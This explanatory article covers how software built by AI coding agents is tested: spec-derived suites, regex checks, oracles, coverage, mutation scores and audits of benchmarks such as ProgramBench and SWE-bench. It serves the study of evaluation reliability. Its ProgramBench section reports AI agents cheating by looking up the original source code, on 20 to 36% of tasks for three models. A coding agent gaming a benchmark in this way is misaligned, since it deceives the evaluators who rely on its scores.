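# Testing software built by AI agents: specification-derived test suites, regex feature checks and their reliability

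## What the checks are and how they can be wrong

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers now test programs built by AI coding agents as well as those written by people. A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that repeatedly edits files, runs commands and reads the results until it reports that the job is finished. The person who wants the program supplies a specification, a statement of what the software must do. To check the program, evaluators usually run a suite of tests derived from the specification. Sometimes they add a cruder check and search the code or the output for a text pattern.

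### Why evaluators rely on automatic checks

Agents write far more code than people can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. The agents took 11 days, wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, and added more than a million lines. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and found that 200 lines an hour or less is an effective rate for one reviewer. Even at that rate, reviews caught only somewhat more than half of the defects in the code. At 200 lines an hour, one minute of the agents' peak output would take six and a half hours to read, and a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Sumner relied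 instead on a test suite with a million assertions (single conditions that must hold) and on further copies of the model told to look for faults in each change.

Many agent-written changes go unread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to fairly popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. This is not purely neglect of machine-made code, because in projects that also received human-written changes, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. However, a quarter of the human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent.

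Automatic checks are also easy to repeat. An agent given the same task twice may write two different programs, so evaluators run each task many times and must grade every attempt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, groups tests and text patterns as one type of grader and describes them as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. Human graders set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. The main weakness of the automatic graders, according to the guide, is that they may reject a valid solution that departs from the expected form.

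### Specification, test and suite

A specification can be a page of prose, a public standard such as the definition of a file format, or an existing program whose behaviour the new one must match, as the new version of Bun had to match the old. Ideally, a specification is complete, precise and verifiable, according to the *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, an international board that certifies testers, but few specifications are all three.

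A test consists of an input and an oracle, which decides whether the observed behaviour is right. The input may be a single value or a long sequence of actions. The oracle may compare the output with a stored answer or check a rule that every correct output must obey. A suite is a set of tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) writes it as a finite set *T* of pairs (*x*, *o*) of input and oracle, and counts a program as accepted when it passes every test in *T*. Many evaluations instead report the share of tests passed.

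In a spec-derived suite, the test author works from the specification, not from the agent's code. The same tests can therefore be used on any program that is supposed to meet the specification, whatever its internal design. This also keeps the tests independent of the program. When one agent writes both, a single misreading of the specification can affect both, so an incorrect program passes its tests. For the same reason, ISTQB allows a test oracle (the source of expected results) to be a manual, an expert or another program, but not the code under test.

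Test authors often keep a reference implementation, a program they take to be correct. They can run it to get expected results, or run the suite on it to check the tests, since a test that the reference implementation fails is suspect. Evaluators also distinguish a visible suite, which the building agent can run while it works, from a hidden suite, which it never sees. An agent can fit its code to the visible tests, so its results on the two suites can differ.

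### An example: the note service

The following example is invented. A customer asks an agent for a web service that keeps notes, and the specification has four requirements:

1. Creating a note returns an id.
2. Search ignores letter case.
3. A deleted note never appears in any list, search or export.
4. Log-in is limited to five attempts a minute.

Suppose that the specification also gives the web addresses of the service, so that a test author can write requests without seeing the code. A functional test for the third requirement, in the programming language Python, might then look like this:

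```python
def test_deleted_note_is_gone(client):
    reply = client.post("/notes", json={"text": "lemons quokka"})
    note_id = reply.json()["id"]
    views = ["/notes", "/search?q=lemons", "/export"]

    for view in views:
        assert "quokka" in client.get(view).text

    client.delete(f"/notes/{note_id}")

    for view in views:
        assert "quokka" not in client.get(view).text
```

The test creates a note, looks for it in the list, the search results and the export, then deletes it and looks in the same three places again. These eight requests are the input. The lines that begin with `assert` are the oracle, and the test fails if any of their conditions is false. Without the first three lookups, a service that stored nothing would pass. The oracle checks for "quokka", a word that is in the note but not in the search query, because a search page may repeat the query even when it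 finds nothing ("no results for lemons").

For the fourth requirement the evaluator uses a regex feature check. A regular expression, or regex, is a string of characters that describes a pattern of text, and most programming tools can search files for such patterns. This one describes a line of code that would set the limit:

```
limit\("5\s*(/|per)\s*minute"\)
```

From left to right it reads:

- `limit` stands for those five letters.
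- `\(` stands for an opening bracket. A bare bracket has a special meaning in the notation, and the backslash cancels it.
- `"5` stands for a double quotation mark and the digit 5.
- `\s*` stands for any number of blank characters, including none: `\s` is one blank, and the star means "as many as there are".
- `(/|per)` stands for either a slash or the letters "per". The bar separates the alternatives, and the brackets show where the choice begins and ends.
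- `\s*minute"` stands for optional blanks again, then the word "minute" and a quotation mark.
- `\)` stands for a closing bracket.

The pattern matches both `@limiter.limit("5 per minute")` and `@limiter.limit("5/minute")`, two ways a Python programmer might declare the limit. The check passes if the pattern matches anywhere in the source code.

### Sampling behaviour and sampling text

The deletion test checks a sample of the service's behaviour. It sends the running service one sequence of requests, out of the endless number that users could send, and examines the responses. The log-in pattern searches text, so the service doesn't have to be running, and a match shows only that a file contains certain characters. In the ISTQB glossary's terms, the deletion test is functional testing, and the log-in pattern would be static analysis, the examination of code without running it.

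The difference affects what a result can prove. If the oracle of the deletion test is right, a single fail is conclusive, because the requirement forbids any reappearance. A pass is weaker evidence, because the program could still fail on a sequence the test didn't try. Sion and April point out that far more programs pass a given suite than meet the specification, because the suite covers only a small part of the possible inputs. With the log-in pattern, neither result is conclusive. A match doesn't show that the line takes effect or that it protects the log-in page, and a non-match doesn't rule out a limit written another way.

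An evaluator could also test the fourth requirement by behaviour, sending six log-in attempts within a minute and checking whether the service refuses the sixth. That needs a running service, a test account and some control over the clock, whereas the pattern is one line and runs in a few milliseconds. The distinction between the two methods is not perfectly sharp, since the deletion test's oracle also looks for a word in text. But the running program produced that text, so whether the word appears is part of the program's behaviour.

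### The test oracle problem

Every test depends on an oracle, which is a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and a good oracle can be hard to find. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle only has to multiply the input by itself, though this repeats the program's own calculation. For harder tasks, deciding what the right output is can be as hard as producing it. To say which of ten thousand notes a search should return, a test author needs a correct search. The author also has to settle questions that the specification may leave open, such as whether a search for "STRASSE" should find a note with the German word "Straße", whose "ß" is traditionally capitalised as "SS". Barr and colleagues observe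 that decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically did nothing to solve this problem, because someone or something still has to judge the result for each input. They sorted 694 publications by where that judgement comes from. In 317 it comes from a formal specification, and in 245 from some other source, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 rely on obvious signs of trouble such as a crash, and the remaining 56 deal with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge.

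The survey also defines two ways an oracle can be wrong. It compares the actual oracle, *D*, with a "ground truth", *G*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in trivial cases. For an observed piece of behaviour *a*, *D*(*a*) means that the actual oracle accepts it, and *G*(*a*) means that it really is acceptable. The oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), so that it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), so that it accepts all correct behaviour. In general no oracle is both. An oracle that checks only for crashes accepts a great deal of wrong behaviour, and one that requires an exact match with a stored answer may reject an equally good answer in another form.

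These definitions concern one run of a program, but evaluators want a verdict on the whole program. Even with a perfect oracle, a suite can accept a defective program, because the defect may be in behaviour that no test exercises. It can reject a correct program only if an oracle or the machinery that runs the tests is faulty.

### Four verdicts

A check either passes or fails a program, and the program either meets the requirement or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The note service can illustrate them.

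| Verdict | Meets the requirement? | Deletion test | Log-in pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pass | Yes | The deleted note is gone for good, and the test passes. | The matching line guards the log-in page, and the limit works. |
| Right fail | No | Search still returns the deleted note, and the test fails. | The service has no limit, and the pattern finds no match. |
| False pass | No | Deleted notes come back when the service restarts, which the test never tries. | The matching line sits in a comment, which Python ignores. |
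| False fail | Yes | The export takes a few seconds to prepare, which the specification permits, so the test's first look finds no note. | The limit sits in the settings of the web server, outside the code that the evaluator searched. |

A verdict can also be correct by luck. If the pattern matches a line in a comment while the web server enforces the limit, the check correctly passes the software, even though the comment has no effect.

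Some runs fit none of the four labels. ISTQB's glossary has a separate result, "error", for cases where it is unclear whether the program is at fault, and evaluators who count errors as fails can mislead themselves. Sion and April discovered after their experiment that their own software had called some tests without the arguments they needed. Those tests failed on every program, including the reference implementation, and made up 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had at first counted as invalid.

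The literature has no agreed names for the two mistakes a check can make, passing a wrong program and failing a correct one, and the most common term, "false positive", is used for both. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which presents a method for generating tests for programming problems, treats a program that passes as the positive case, so a false positive is a wrong program that passes. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) likewise defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests. Professional testers treat the defect as the positive case, so for ISTQB a false positive is the report of a defect that does not exist, and a missed defect is a false negative. Security specialists do the same. *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, gives as one meaning an alert that wrongly indicates a vulnerability. A "5%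 false-positive rate" may therefore mean that a suite passes 5% of wrong programs or fails 5% of correct ones, and readers can tell which only from the paper's own definition. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the unambiguous terms "miss" and "false alarm". "False pass" and "false fail", which ISTQB lists as synonyms for its own terms, are just as clear.

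## How a test suite is derived from a specification

A test's expected result has to come from the specification, so the way a test writer derives it depends on the specification's form. If the specification is prose, the test writer reads it and works out each expected result. If it is a public standard, other people have often written the tests already. If it is an existing program, the test writer can run it and record what it does.

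### From prose

The test writer first splits the specification into claims that can each be false on their own. Sion and April give the example of a document service in which users can read only the documents they own, and they split this requirement into four claims. The service returns nothing to someone who has not logged in. No request by one user returns another user's document, whether directly or through a list, a search or an export. An expired log-in token does not work, and a deleted document never comes back. The deletion claim doesn't follow from the original requirement, and Sion and April list deriving such claims without inventing requirements as an unsolved problem.

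For each claim the author then chooses inputs and writes down the expected results before running the program. Inputs on either side of a limit are especially useful, because programmers often misplace a limit by one. The note service's fourth requirement, five log-in attempts a minute, might give these tests:

| Claim | Input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepts five attempts. | Five log-ins with a wrong password within a minute | Five replies of "wrong password" |
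| It refuses a sixth. | One more log-in in the same minute, with the right password | A refusal |
| The limit expires. | A log-in with the right password more than a minute later | The log-in succeeds |

Writing the table exposes a gap in the requirement, which doesn't say whether the limit applies to each account, each network address or the whole service. If the test author picks one reading without asking, the tests may fail correct software, so it is better to ask the customer. Language models notice some of these gaps. In an experiment by Sion and April, models that wrote tests from the specification alone noted at least one open question in 91% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. One was whether ignoring letter case extends beyond the basic Latin alphabet, which the models raised in four out of five runs.

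### From a public conformance suite

A conformance suite is a published set of tests for checking whether an implementation follows a standard. One such suite, html5lib-tests, covers HTML, the markup language of web pages. The HTML standard defines how a parser, which turns markup into a tree of elements, must handle both correct and broken pages. A typical input is `<b><p></b></i>`, in which the `<b>` and `<p>` tags overlap and `</i>` has no opening tag. The expected result is the tree that the standard prescribes for that input.

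Stenström (2025), in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, describes using this suite to build a parser in Python. He asked an agent for a basic parser and connected the tests, and the parser passed fewer than 1% of them. He then told the agent to keep working without asking questions. It ran the tests, looked at the failures and changed the code, and the pass rate rose to about 30% and eventually, with newer models, to 100%. The finished parser was slow, so he threw it away and started again, this time with the agent consulting html5ever, an existing Rust parser. The second version also went from under 1% to 100% with the same tests. The final program has about 3,000 lines and passes more than 8,500 tests. Stenström reviewed the code as it came in, but he writes that he still doesn't know how to solve the hardest problems in HTML parsing himself.

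He also ran the suite on other parsers to see how unusual a perfect score was. None scored above 90%. html5lib scored 88%, and lxml, one of the most popular Python parsers, scored 1%. A parser can evidently be widely used despite a low conformance score, since most web pages don't consist mainly of edge cases.

A conformance suite can be used to test implementations in any programming language. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes a JavaScript version that took four and a half hours and a handful of prompts to produce and passes 9,200 of the tests. Other programmers followed with versions in OCaml and Swift. Willison's *swift-justhtml* (2025) reports the Swift developer's timings of several parsers on the same job: 1,035 milliseconds for the JavaScript version, 1,313 for Swift and 4,189 for the Python original. The suite does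 not detect these differences in speed because it checks only the trees the parsers produce.

### From a running program

Most programs have no conformance suite. When the task is to rebuild an existing program, however, that program can supply the expected results. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, write each test as a triple (*a*, *s*, *B*(*a*, *s*)), where *a* is the text typed on the command line, *s* is any further input, and *B*(*a*, *s*) is what the reference program *B* produces from them. If *B′* is the new program and there are *N* tests, its score is

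(number of tests for which *B′*(*a*, *s*) = *B*(*a*, *s*)) / *N*.

The reference program's behavior determines what is correct where the documentation doesn't say. Chen and colleagues give the example of gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. Its introductory page shows a few typical commands, but the program has a large library of functions for mathematics, networking, encryption and other purposes, and each handles bad input in its own way. The drawback is that the reference program's bugs also become requirements, because they appear in the recorded output.

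Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, applied this method to 200 open-source programs, from small command-line utilities to the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. For each program they proceeded as follows:

1. An agent compiles the program from its source code. The result is the reference implementation.
2. An agent studies the program, its source code, its documentation and any tests its developers wrote. It then writes tests that run the program and check what a user could observe, such as printed text, new files or the exit code, a number by which a program reports success or failure.
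3. The agent measures which lines of the source code its tests execute, and writes more tests to reach the lines they miss.
4. A linter, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, flags tests with weak assertions, and the agent revises them.
5. The pipeline runs the remaining tests on the reference implementation several times and discards any that do not pass every time. It also discards tests that a dummy program, one that is obviously wrong, can pass.

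This process produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. About a fifth came from the developers' own suites, and most came from the loop in the third step. Yang and colleagues got only about 28 tests per program when they instead asked an agent for a comprehensive suite in a single prompt, and about 52 when they used six prompts on separate topics.

One test of zstd, a compression tool, compresses 4,096 random bytes and runs zstd's integrity check, which must succeed. It then sets the middle byte of the compressed file to 255 and runs the check again, and zstd must report an error. Even the reference implementation fails this test about once in 256 runs, because the data are random and the middle byte is sometimes already 255, which leaves the file intact. A few repeated runs would rarely reveal this flaw.

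The linter has 21 rules. It flags a test that checks only the exit code, because any program that runs without crashing would pass, and a test that accepts either of two outputs when only one is right. It also flags a search for fewer than 15 characters of text, which may match by accident. That rule would flag the note service's deletion test, which looks for "quokka". A flagged test can still be used, though. One of Yang and colleagues' example tests searches the output of the database DuckDB for the three letters "Bob".

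Even so, the linter and the trial runs improved the tests considerably. For an average program, they cut the share of tests that the dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the final step removed those remaining tests too. Yang and colleagues tried four models on both sets of tests. The models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter set, and their ranking did not change.

### ProgramBench results

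In the benchmark, the building agent receives the compiled program and its documentation. It may run the program but not read its code, and it never sees the tests. It has no internet access, because agents with access looked up the original source code. In a trial with four models, a panel of nine AI judges found cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks for three of them and on 1% for the fourth, although the judges often disagreed.

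Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none produced a program that passed every test on any of the 200 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52.0% of the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 51.2% and GPT-5.4 passed 38.3%. The lack of perfect scores is partly a result of the strict standard. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, independently of the others, it would pass them all less than half the time. The averages don't measure the share of features that work, and one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

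Chen and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 fully solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. They raised the pass rates of four models by 6.9 to 21.3% by having a separate agent explore the reference program and write a specification before coding began. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page, which collects results for 12 models, does not list the benchmark as saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. Scores for some newer models are hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, gives Claude Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, where falling back means passing a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A score listed for Fable 5 may therefore partly belong to Opus 4.8.

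The same method works for programs with graphical interfaces. *RecreationWorld* (Alibaba Token Hub, 2026) had agents rebuild 250 applications for desktop computers, Android phones and the web. Some of its tests read text and the state of buttons through the interfaces that screen readers use, and others check layout and colour from screenshots. Each assertion had to pass on the original application and then satisfy a human reviewer. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 58.1%, but it passed all the non-visual tests on only 2.8% of tasks.

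### Coverage and mutation score

The agent that wrote the ProgramBench tests was trying to raise coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches (the paths it can take at a decision) that a suite executes. A second measure, the mutation score, uses mutants, which are copies of a program with one deliberate fault each. The score is the share of mutants that a suite "kills", meaning that at least one test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

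Suppose that the note service decides about log-ins with this function, where `attempt` is 1 for the first attempt in a minute, 2 for the next, and so on:

```python
def allowed(attempt):
    if attempt <= 5:
        return True
    return False
```

A suite with two tests, which require `allowed(1)` to be true and `allowed(20)` to be false, executes every line, so coverage is 100%. Both tests still pass if `<=` is changed to `<`, although this mutant wrongly refuses the fifth attempt. They also pass if the 5 is changed to 15, which triples the limit. Adding tests for attempts 5 and 6 kills both mutants but leaves coverage at 100%. Coverage would still be 100% if the tests called the function without checking its results.

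Coverage is the weaker evidence because it shows only which lines the tests run. To detect a fault in a line, a test must also use an input for which the fault changes the outcome, and have an oracle that detects the change. Low coverage is still informative, since a suite cannot detect a fault in a line it never runs. Sion and April cite a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage did not correlate strongly with a suite's effectiveness once they controlled for the number of tests. Sion and April also cite research in which the detection of mutants did correlate with the detection of real faults.

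ProgramBench's test suites have good coverage by the usual standards. Across 100 programs, they execute 79.7% of lines on average, against 56.8% for the developers' own suites. Many developers' tests examine single functions rather than the whole program, so ProgramBench also compares coverage on 12 programs whose developers do test the whole program. On those, the developers' suites are slightly ahead, with 66% against 62%. But coverage only limits which faults a suite could detect. ProgramBench tests its oracles with the dummy program, which is wrong about everything and is therefore much easier to detect than a mutant with one fault.

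Stenström used coverage to decide which code to delete. He reasoned that the HTML tests covered everything important, so he had the agent delete any line they did not execute. One part of the parser shrank from 786 lines to 453 and became faster. He then worried that he had removed too much and asked for a fuzzer, a program that generates random and malformed input. The fuzzer broke the parser even though the parser passed the whole conformance suite. He does not say whether the deleted lines would have prevented those failures, but either way the suite had not covered everything important. He had each fault fixed and added a test for it, and the parser then handled 3 million generated pages without breaking.

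Mutation scores take a lot of computation for a large program, because the evaluator has to rerun the suite for every mutant. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. The biggest problem is that the score depends on which mutants the evaluator chooses.

### How strong agent-written suites are

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measures how well agents can write a complete test suite from a prose specification. The researchers started from ProgramBench and kept 165 of its programs, after removing tests that needed the internet or too much computing power, or that gave inconsistent results. An agent then used the remaining tests to write a detailed specification for each program, with a median length of about 5,600 words. The researchers had other agents build programs and tests from these specifications, and corrected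 the text wherever it caused a failure. They also made an average of 74 mutants per program, each violating a single requirement.

The agents under test received only the specification. Egashira and colleagues define validity as the share of an agent's tests that pass on the reference implementation. They count only valid tests towards the mutation score, because a test that failed every program would otherwise kill every mutant. They also had each agent build the program from the same specification and ran the reference suite on the result.

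| Agent's model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The last column also shows that, with a full written specification, the best agents of October 2026 pass over 90% of largely the same tests as in ProgramBench. This suggests they can build most of this software once they know what it should do.

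Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's tests are valid, yet together they miss 45% of the mutants. One mutant of the code-search tool ast-grep ignores every file after the first, although the specification allows several. Claude Opus 5 caught it with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed it. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so it missed the mutant.

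Unclear specifications do not explain the low scores. When Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program, the validity of its tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its suites had only about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites. More reasoning helped somewhat, raising the model's mutation score from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest. Combining three models' suites helped little, killing 59% of all mutants compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5's suites alone.

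The share of real bugs that such a suite would find may be higher or lower than 55%. Egashira and colleagues deliberately selected narrow faults, and 73% of their mutants fail exactly one test in the reference suite, which has a median of 679 tests. A typical programming mistake may affect more behaviour and be easier to catch. But the specifications were also unusually thorough. For 30 programs with extensive official documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when the researchers gave it that documentation instead of their own specifications.

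*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' tests with human developers' tests, one requirement at a time. Its benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, contains 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects. The developers wrote them in Gherkin, a notation that describes a situation, an action and an expected outcome in lines that begin with "Given", "When" and "Then". The agent writes a test after seeing the requirement and parts of the project, but not the code that fulfils the requirement. Qi and colleagues then run the test on the complete program and on a set of mutants.

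They evaluated eight combinations of agent and model on 2,051 of the requirements. The combination with the most passing tests, Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote a test that passed on the correct program in 82.8% of cases. In only 33.8% of cases, the test also killed every mutant that the developers' test kills. That standard is strict, and the passing tests killed 91% of those mutants on average. But lowering the threshold to 95% of those mutants raised the success rate to only 53.9%.

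Of the weaker tests, 77.9% executed at least one faulty line that the developers' test catches, but passed anyway. In six of the projects, Qi and colleagues also looked at passing tests that executed nearly the same lines as the developers' test. Depending on the project, between 17% and 70% of these missed at least one mutant.

Qi and colleagues examined 200 of the weaker tests and traced nearly all of them to something the requirement left unstated. In one project, requirements name a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compare the whole response. Of 320 passing tests that agents wrote for these requirements, 9 killed all the mutants. When one of the researchers added the missing expectation in plain words, without mentioning any code, the number of fully successful tests from one agent rose from 2 to 14 out of 17. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the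 requirements. An agent that checks exactly the fields a requirement names has read it correctly, although its test is weaker than the developers'. In 120 of the 200 cases, however, the agent could have found the missing information elsewhere in the project.

### Who writes the tests

An agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misreading into both. For example, it may take "five attempts a minute" as a limit for the whole service when the customer meant a limit for each user. The risk depends on where the expected results come from. In ProgramBench, a test author's misreading does little harm because the pipeline discards tests that fail on the reference implementation. A conformance suite comes from people not involved in the new program. New software built from a prose specification has neither safeguard, so who writes the tests matters most there.

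Sion and April ran a pre-registered study, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, to test whether a separate author helps. They used one small web service for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, each with ten requirements. To avoid testing only faults of their own design, they had models from two other companies write the booking and loan services. The three services had 46 seeded faults, mutants chosen to pass a small visible test suite and fail a hidden one.

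In each run, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 built a service from its specification and wrote its own tests. A verifier then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The verifier was the same model in a fresh context, so it saw none of the builder's conversation or tests. A second verifier used GPT-5.5, a model from another provider. Sion and April ran every service five times and counted how often each set of tests caught each fault.

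On average, the builder's tests detected 85.1% of the seeded faults and the fresh-context verifier's tests detected 95.4%. The verifier's tests detected 11 faults more often than the builder's did, the builder's detected one more often, and the other 34 were ties. A split this uneven would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.006). The gain came from the document and booking services. On the loan service, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time. Most of the gain also came from reading the specification without the code. The two-stage verifier made 27 detections only with tests it wrote before seeing the code, and 7 only with tests it wrote afterwards.

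One of the faults concerned repeated payments. The specification requires the service to recognise a repeated request from the same user, even after the user logs out and back in. The builder programmed this correctly every time but never tested it, so its tests accepted a faulty version that recognised repeats only within one log-in session. The fresh-context verifier caught this fault or a similar one in 6 of 10 chances, and the builder caught none.

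GPT-5.5, the model from another provider, detected 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder's own tests. The Claude verifier detected every fault that GPT-5.5 did, plus thirteen more. This doesn't settle whether using a different model, which might make different mistakes, helps in general, because Sion and April compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this task.

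The study also couldn't measure the danger of a shared misreading, because none occurred. All 15 programs the builder wrote passed the hidden tests. The fresh context corrected a different weakness, an agent's tendency to test only what it thought of while building. The specifications were short and precise, and misreadings may be more common in larger projects.

Tests written by a separate author can also be wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests had false oracles, meaning they failed on the reference implementation because of what they expected rather than a technical fault. Most of these tests required behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords with characters that a computer cannot encode. Even this low rate matters when a program must pass every test. After Sion and April corrected a technical fault in their own software, the two-stage Claude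 verifier's tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15 programs, all of them correct.

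## Correct software that fails the tests

Recent audits of coding benchmarks have found four main reasons why correct programs fail hidden tests. A test may require a detail that the specification leaves open, or it may contradict the specification. It may require more accuracy than the prescribed method can achieve. It may also be unstable, so that the same program passes on one run and fails on the next.

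### Details that the specification leaves open

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, and its successors. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. The hidden tests come from the developers' own change to the code. The issue is therefore the specification, but the developers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix and had no reason to allow for other fixes.

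In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The tests enforced one particular way of writing the fix in 35.5% of the tasks, and checked functionality that the task description leaves out in 18.8%.

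One narrow test concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram-drawing component read type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name. A solution without a function of that name fails before any test has run. A wide test concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covers one missing root, but the developers fixed three issues in a single change, and the tests cover all three.

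The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that were hard for o3, and unfair tests make tasks harder, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share across all 500 would be 16%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated this share by asking two AI models whether the tests would pass every correct fix by competent developers who had read the issue but not the tests or the original fix. Both models answered no for 23% of the tasks. Among tasks that could be classified as fair or unfair from earlier evidence, both answered no for 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones.

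One flagged task is to fix a date-entry form in the web framework Django, which crashes when a user submits an enormous year. The test requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify a return value. For other invalid dates, the form already returns whatever the user submitted. A fix that does the same here stops the crash but fails the test.

On average, the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Agents that solved a flagged task may have guessed the missing detail, worked it out from the surrounding code or seen it in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter.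 Narrow tests can therefore favour a model that has memorised the original fix over one that has solved the problem independently.

### Confirming a false fail

A wrong program that passes proves that a test is weak, but a failing program doesn't by itself prove that a test is faulty, because the program may be wrong. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, by writing programs that ought to pass. Two AI models looked for assertions that might reject a correct fix. For each one, they wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the developers' version in the detail in question, then ran the tests on it. The audit counted a task as faulty if the tests rejected an alternative that the model considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

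By this standard, the tests for 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) could reject correct fixes. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue does not request. Unstated function names, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. Running the alternative shows that the test depends on the detail, but someone still has to judge whether the alternative is reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without seeing the models' verdicts, and both thought the issue left the detail open in 33 cases. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 55%.

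Faulty tests were most common among the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. To check whether the tests caused the failures, Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue and ran the model again. On 154 repaired tasks, the model succeeded 2.1 more times out of eight on average, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

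False fails also affect training, because developers often reward coding agents when the tests pass. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and more detailed specifications. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

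An automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often settles what an instruction leaves vague. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
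- Five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

The problems fell mainly into four categories, and one of them produces false passes:

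| Category | Problem | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the code that the prompt does not specify. | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. | False fail |
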